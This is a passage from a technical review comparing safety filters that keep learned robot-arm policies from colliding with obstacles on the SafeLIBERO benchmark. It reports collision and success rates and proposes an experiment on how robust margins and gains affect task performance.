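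With stationary obstacles, the two filters performed about equally. Averaged over Levels I and II, collision-free success was 15.8 per cent without a filter, 59.4 per cent with the fixed-position filter and 56.8 per cent with KNOWS. The fixed-position filter had its largest lead in the Long suite at Level II, where it reached 42.5 per cent and KNOWS reached 24.0 per cent.

Part of that difference may come from KNOWS treating even the target as an obstacle when it can't confidently identify which object the policy is reaching for. If no command then satisfies all the constraints, the arm stops. The published results don't include how often either happens. Too much caution can't fully explain the difference, though, because the arm also had collisions in more of these episodes when using KNOWS (39.5 per cent against 14.0).

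Some failures on long tasks begin early. Park, Zhang and colleagues recorded the policy's attention weights in 80 Long episodes at Level I with the fixed-position filter running, and measured how strongly the policy attended to the target before the first grasp, or in the first third of the episode if that ended sooner. Across all pairs of one successful and one failed episode, attention was higher in the successful one 89 per cent of the time. Low early attention could therefore warn an operator that the arm is unlikely to finish, although the result does not settle whether the filter had already disturbed the policy.

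### When the filter protects the whole arm

AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the hand. Wilkinson and colleagues built a filter that covers the whole arm and any object it is holding, and compared it with AEGIS under the same conditions. Their three published rates are enough to work out how all the episodes ended.

| Outcome | No filter | AEGIS | Whole-arm filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |
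| Completed with a collision | 30.8% | 13.7% | 3.4% |
| Not completed, no collision | 4.8% | 18.6% | 39.1% |
| Not completed, with a collision | 46.1% | 13.3% | 5.4% |

The arm collided in 8.8 per cent of episodes with the whole-arm filter, compared with 27.0 per cent with AEGIS. The whole-arm filter's task success rate, counting episodes with collisions, was 12.6 percentage points lower, but its rate of success without a collision was about the same. Most of the episodes in which the arm no longer collided ended with the task unfinished.

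The third row is the closest these tests come to measuring how often robots stayed safe but got stuck. It overstates how much the filter reduced task completion, because the policy failed in about half of all episodes even without the filter, and many of the unfinished tasks would have failed anyway. Wilkinson and colleagues describe some failures as unnecessary, particularly when the arm was already holding an object. In those cases, the policy's next movement was unsafe, and reaching the goal would have required a longer plan than the policy could make. In other cases, the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

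More protection does not always reduce the success rate. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of the whole-arm filter, collision-free success fell from 52.1 to 38.0 per cent, and success regardless of collisions fell slightly.

Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, tested another whole-arm filter on SafeLIBERO. The arm avoided collisions in 97.4 per cent of episodes, made up of 59.4 per cent in which it completed the task and 38 per cent in which it did not. They count collisions differently from Wilkinson and colleagues, so these figures cannot be used to rank the two filters.

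### Finding another way round

The route-guided repair of Park, Hong and colleagues, which steers the arm around a blocked path, did slightly better than AEGIS. Plain success rose slightly, collision-free episodes rose from 64.7 to 69.1 per cent, and collision-free success rose from 47.2 to 49.7 per cent. The average episode lengthened from 110 to 118 steps.

These gains are too small for the test to detect reliably. Each method had 320 episodes, with ten per task at each level, which is enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points. The gain in collision-free success was eight episodes, or 2.5 points. The results also varied between suites, with collision-free success rising from 41.3 to 55.0 per cent on Object and falling from 73.8 to 67.5 per cent on Goal, where a detour may have been unnecessary.

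English and colleagues correct the path earlier, while the policy is still generating it. The π0.5 policy produces ten actions at a time by refining random noise in steps. Their method applies a barrier condition to all ten actions after each step, so the policy can adapt the rest of the motion to the correction. On the Long suite, they report 76.8 per cent success against 43.8 per cent for AEGIS, with similar rates of collision avoidance. Some of that 33-point difference may come from better information, because their method took the obstacle positions from the simulator. Their AEGIS figures match the published results, for which AEGIS had to find the obstacle with cameras.

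O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis (2026), in *DetAug*, gave all their methods the same information. They trained a small policy on demonstrations with random detours added, used it to generate 32 detours at a time and chose the one with the least predicted collision. They compared this method with AEGIS on a policy of the same design. The two avoided collisions about equally often, in 65.4 per cent of episodes with the detours and 64.2 per cent with AEGIS. The robot finished the task in 67.6 per cent of episodes with the detours but only 35.9 per cent with AEGIS, which often ran out of time. A policy trained to take detours could therefore finish many of the tasks that AEGIS did not, without more collisions.

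O'Mahoney and colleagues also left out about a fifth of the benchmark. In those tasks, every demonstrated grasp would have hit an obstacle, and all the methods scored close to zero. If a filter blocks such a grasp, the robot will fail the task however small the filter's margin is, unless the policy can produce another grasp.

### Testing the margin itself

None of these experiments measures how much a robust margin reduces task performance. AEGIS assumes that the hand moves at exactly 0.2 times the command, in metres per second, and uses a fixed gain of 10 with no term for model error. With that gain, a hand approaching at 0.2 m/s starts to slow only 2 cm from the obstacle's ellipsoid. English and colleagues keep an extra centimetre of clearance but do not base it on model error. Park, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter's safety depends on how accurately the arm tracks its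 commands, but they check this only through the collision rate.

Errors in perception also hide the effect of the model. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the collisions that remain when AEGIS is used to identifying the wrong obstacle, locating it incorrectly or fitting an ellipsoid that is too small. Before fitting the ellipsoid, AEGIS discards the 20 per cent of measured points farthest from the centre, which removes stray readings but can also cut off part of the obstacle. Even when Wilkinson and colleagues identified the obstacle for it, AEGIS had collisions in 27 per cent of episodes.

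A few studies have varied a filter's settings on other systems. Nakamura and colleagues tried two gains on their real arm, with a learned barrier and no known model error. Kushwaha and Biron varied several settings on simulated walking robots and found that only the margin mattered much. Changing how fast h could fall altered the violation rate by less than half a percentage point. An arm among obstacles may behave differently, because a few centimetres can determine whether it reaches its target.

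A direct test would use one policy and take the obstacle shapes from the simulator, so that perception added no error. The simulator would make the hand drift at a steady speed of up to 4 cm/s, in a direction that changed between episodes. Drift is a better choice than an error proportional to the command because, as the wall robot showed, a proportional error does no harm near a stationary obstacle. The filter would run with assumed drift bounds of 0, 2, 4 and 8 cm/s and gains of 2, 5 and 10. The test would repeat the same scenes with an oracle filter, which is given the actual drift, and with no filter.

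When there is no drift, the margin keeps the hand away from an obstacle by a distance equal to the assumed bound divided by the gain. At a gain of 10, that distance is 8 mm even for the largest bound, so the margin might have almost no effect on the task. At a gain of 2, it is 4 cm, which could put a target beside an obstacle out of reach. Real arms may need the lower gain because their readings are delayed. Under the limit given earlier, a gain of 10 allows a delay of less than 0.04 seconds, and one control step in SafeLIBERO lasts 0.05 seconds.

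The difference in collision-free success between the oracle and the filter with the correct bound would measure the loss from not knowing the drift. The further loss at twice the correct bound would measure the effect of overestimating it. Part of both losses could come from distribution shift, since a larger margin pushes the arm farther from its usual path. Repeating the test with a policy trained on varied paths, as Huang and colleagues did, would show how large that part is. The benchmark's 1,600 episodes per setting are enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points between two settings, so testing all twelve combinations of bound and gain would take 19,200 episodes.
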